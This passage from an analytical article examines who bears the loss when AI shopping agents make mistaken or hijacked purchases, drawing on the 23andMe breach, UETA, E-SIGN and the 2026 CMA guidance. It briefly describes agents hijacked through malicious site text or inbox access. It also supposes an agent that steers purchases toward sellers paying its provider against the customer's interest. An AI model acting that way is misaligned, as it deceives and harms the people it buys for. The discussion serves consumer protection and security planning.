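23andMe's logs were little help in the investigation because a software error made them record one of the company's internal addresses, instead of the visitor's, for each download of raw genetic data. The company therefore could not search for downloads from the attacker's known addresses. A shop that wants to use its log in a dispute over an agent should test in advance that the log records the right information.

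### How far the precedent covers agents

The decision applies directly to an account thief, whether the thief uses an agent or an ordinary script. Its implications for a hijacked agent are less clear, because the customer willingly gave that agent access. Researchers have published hijacking attacks since at least 2025, so an operator would struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable. But a site can prevent far fewer of these attacks than thefts with leaked passwords, and Article 32 requires only appropriate measures.

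23andMe's security improvements would do little against a hijacked agent. Since November 2023, customers who log in with a password have had to enter an emailed code, which doesn't stop an agent with access to the inbox. Customers can also mark a browser as trusted for 400 days, and a local agent in that browser would presumably be trusted too. The site asks for the customer's date of birth before allowing a download of genetic data, but an agent may well find that date in the inbox.

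The ICO nevertheless considered the company's security as a whole compliant by the end of 2024. Its investigation concerned stolen passwords, so the same measures might not be enough for another operator if agents regularly used its customers' accounts.

The ICO's criticism of the warnings is easier to apply to websites. If a shop wants customers to keep agents away from an inbox that receives login codes, it should say so on the page where they choose to receive codes by email.

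### Can software make a contract for its user?

American law has accepted contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The two most important statutes are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act, which applies nationwide. Both define an "electronic agent" broadly, as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, concludes that today's AI agents arguably fit the definition.

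Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. E-SIGN, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

UETA treats an electronic order as a person's own if it was that person's act, and its official comments extend this to orders placed by tools the person uses. In one example, a company programs its computer to order goods when stocks reach certain levels, and the order binds the company. An AI agent that buys what its user asked for looks similar.

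Proskauer identifies a weakness in the comparison. According to the comments, the intention behind an automated contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. An AI agent is programmed by its developer but used by the customer, and their interests may differ. For instance, an agent might favour a seller that has a deal with its developer. The customer could then argue that the purchase reflected the developer's intention, though Proskauer doubts that a small conflict of interest would shift liability.

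An order placed by an account thief is not the customer's act, so it does not bind the customer. In a dispute, UETA lets the shop try to show that an order was the customer's act by proving how effective its security procedure was. A signed approval from the customer's phone would therefore help the shop in contract law as well as in a card dispute.

### When can a customer undo a mistaken order?

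In one of Proskauer's examples, a customer asks for two boxes of a dog food called "101 Dalmatians Premium", and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* contains UETA's rules on such errors as that state enacted them. The model law provides three ways to resolve them:

1. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a site's automated system may undo the order if the site offered no way to prevent or correct the mistake. They must tell the site promptly, return or destroy the goods as it reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them.
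2. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that side may undo an order whose error the procedure would have caught.
3. In all other cases, the contract and the general law of mistake apply.

The first rule protects a customer who types 22 instead of 2 on a site with no review page, and the site's terms cannot remove this protection. An operator can avoid claims under the rule by showing the order again and asking the customer to confirm it. The rule doesn't help with the dog food, because the agent made the mistake, and the official comments limit the rule to errors by individuals and treat an electronic agent's error as a system error.

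The second rule might help if the shop and the customer had agreed that the customer would approve every large order by phone. If the shop shipped 101 two-packs without that approval, the customer could argue that only the shop had broken the agreement. A court would first have to decide whether the agent's misunderstanding was an error "in a transmission between parties". The comments support the customer, because they include as an example of such an error a case in which the buyer's own system changes an order from 100 items to 1,000.

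Under the general law of mistake, a customer has a better chance of undoing an order if the shop had reason to know it was a mistake. An order for 101 two-packs from a household that usually buys two boxes should make a shop suspicious, but an order for one wrong water filter looks normal. Operators therefore have a legal reason to query unusual quantities, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

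It also matters whether the page or the agent was wrong. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to keep old versions of their pages, prices and disclosures so they can prove what they displayed. They wrote after the appeals court called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, which fits how UETA treats electronic agents.

European consumers can usually avoid these questions by using their 14-day right to cancel, which applies whether a person or an agent chose the wrong product. For goods, the period starts on delivery. It can last up to a year longer if the seller didn't tell the customer about the right. A shop cannot be sure that a customer has read a notice that only an agent opened, but the law also requires the shop to send a confirmation that the customer can keep, usually by email. EU law also requires online sellers to let customers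 find and correct errors before they order.

### What agent providers accept and disclaim

If an agent makes a costly mistake, Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service. The firm found that the terms of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for the devices' actions and the accuracy of their output. The terms also required users to indemnify the company, that is, to cover the cost of certain claims against it. If a shop sued the provider over a false order, the provider might try to use such a clause to make the user pay.

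Those devices were an early generation, and terms differ between products and change often. Before connecting an account, a customer should check who pays for mistaken purchases, whether the provider limits what it will pay, how much supervision it expects, and whether there is an indemnity.

A court may refuse to enforce such a term if the provider hid it from users or if it is grossly unfair, and consumer law may prohibit some disclaimers. The terms also do not bind the site, which never agreed to them, so they do not prevent it from suing the provider.

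According to Proskauer, most developers will try to avoid mistaken purchases by asking the user to approve each one. This reduces errors but weakens the user's position in a dispute, since the provider can point to the approval even if the user barely read the request.

Proskauer suggests that competition might lead providers to offer better terms for agents, similar to the promises major AI companies began making in 2023 to protect customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. American Express has made a comparable promise to cover mistakes by registered agents, although it is a card company.

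### What regulators said in 2026

In March 2026, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published guidance for businesses that use agents to answer customers, process refunds or recommend products. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. A shop that unlawfully refuses a refund therefore cannot excuse itself by blaming its software.

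This guidance concerns agents that work for a business. The CMA also published research on agents that act for consumers. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the research explores questions such as what happens when an agent makes a mistake or puts commercial interests ahead of the consumer's. According to another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, existing consumer law applies to conduct by AI systems as well as by people, and the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

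An agent provider is also a business that deals with consumers. If it advertised an agent as working only in the customer's interest while the agent steered purchases to sellers that paid the provider, the CMA could probably act under these rules. The rules are much less useful when an honest provider's agent misreads a page, because such a mistake need not involve a misleading claim or unfair practice.

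### Who should bear the loss in each case?

Where the law is unclear, it makes sense to ask who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, who could have seen it coming, and who had agreed to bear it. The answers differ across the five cases.

The provider can usually prevent an agent's mistakes most cheaply, because one improvement to its software protects every user. It also has both the customer's instruction and the agent's order, while the shop receives only the order. Yet the customer has normally agreed to bear the loss by accepting the provider's terms. A fairer division would make the provider pay when the order contradicts a clear instruction, such as a price limit, and the customer pay when the instruction was vague.

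If an agent is hijacked, the provider is again best placed to act, because it can compare the order with the user's request. The user decides which accounts to connect and can keep the agent out of their main inbox. Nobody has knowingly agreed to bear this loss, even if a general disclaimer covers it. The provider should bear most of it. The site should share it if the attack came through text the site displayed and already knew was malicious, or if the site allowed an irreversible action without further proof.

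**Dishonest customer.** The customer could have prevented the loss at no cost and should bear it. Dishonesty is hard to prove, though, because the shop has no automatic access to the provider's record of the conversation, which might show what the customer asked for. Unless the shop obtained a signed approval as its own evidence, it may have to absorb the loss under the card rules.

A site can prevent most account thefts that use leaked passwords by requiring a second factor, which is easier than persuading every customer to choose a unique password. It can also detect patterns across accounts that no single customer can see. Customers who reuse passwords add to the risk, but the ICO still held 23andMe responsible for its own security. The site should therefore bear losses that a standard precaution would have prevented, except those that payment rules assign to a bank.

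If someone steals session cookies from an agent provider, the provider should pay for the losses, because only it could have secured the cookies. But if the site receives several complaints about the same provider and ignores them for a week, it shares responsibility for the later losses.

These suggestions would make agent providers pay more than their terms may require. The economic reason is that, in Zhang and Xu's model, a provider invests too little in safety when other people bear the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a provider 1 million dollars a year and would prevent losses of 3 million. If the provider bears only a fifth of those losses, it would spend 1 million dollars to save 600,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

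If the provider had to pay for every loss, users would have less reason to give clear instructions or protect their inboxes, and sites would have less reason to check risky actions. Some users would also falsely blame their agents.

The table separates existing duties from the division suggested here.

| Party | Settled law | Contract | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An order that is legally the user's own act binds the user; fraud is the user's responsibility | The site's terms may forbid agents; the provider's terms may make the user responsible for mistakes | Most agents' orders count as the user's act; the user should bear losses from vague instructions |
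| Agent provider | In the EU and UK, it must protect the personal data it handles; it must not mislead consumers | It may promise refunds, disclaim mistakes or require an indemnity | It should bear losses from leaks, most hijackings and clear departures from instructions |
| Site | It must provide appropriate or reasonable security; in the EU, it must accept most cancellations within 14 days | It may offer longer return periods or set conditions for agents | It should require proof before irreversible actions and bear losses that standard precautions would have stopped |

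A court might divide a particular loss differently, for example if it found that a provider's disclaimer was valid or that a shop's page caused the agent's mistake.

### Can small sites afford this?

A small shop could object that it has no security team, cannot negotiate with a large agent provider, and earns too little per order to pay for these protections. It could add that 23andMe's case is a poor guide for a business with three employees, because 23andMe was a leading company with unusually sensitive data.

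Article 32 already takes cost and risk into account, and the ICO considered 23andMe's size and resources when it assessed the company's degree of responsibility. A small shop that holds names, addresses and past orders does not need all the protections that a genetic testing company needs. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the other regulators that endorsed the scraping statement reject a general exemption for small businesses. They note that basic bot detection and rate limits are available on a modest budget, and that a business remains responsible for personal data even if it hires another company to protect that data.

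Some of the most effective measures cost little. The leaked-password service that the ICO recommended is free. A shop can let customers sign in through Google or Apple instead of building its own second factor. About a fifth of 23andMe's customers signed in this way, and the attacker entered none of their accounts. The shop would still need a separate check for risky actions, because signing in through Google would not stop a local agent in a browser that is already signed in to Google.

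A small shop can also reduce what there is to steal. The regulators advise organisations to publish only as much personal information as they can adequately protect, and the same reasoning applies to data inside accounts. A shop could leave card details with its payment company, delete old addresses and let customers buy without an account. If it cannot afford to check gift card purchases properly, it could stop selling gift cards online.

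The objection is stronger for losses the shop could not have prevented. Good security will not stop a customer's agent from ordering the wrong filter, and a small shop may have to refund the money because a dispute would cost more. The shop also has little chance of recovering anything from the agent provider on its own. The companies that supply small shops with software and payment services are better placed to negotiate with agent providers, since they can do so for thousands of shops at once.
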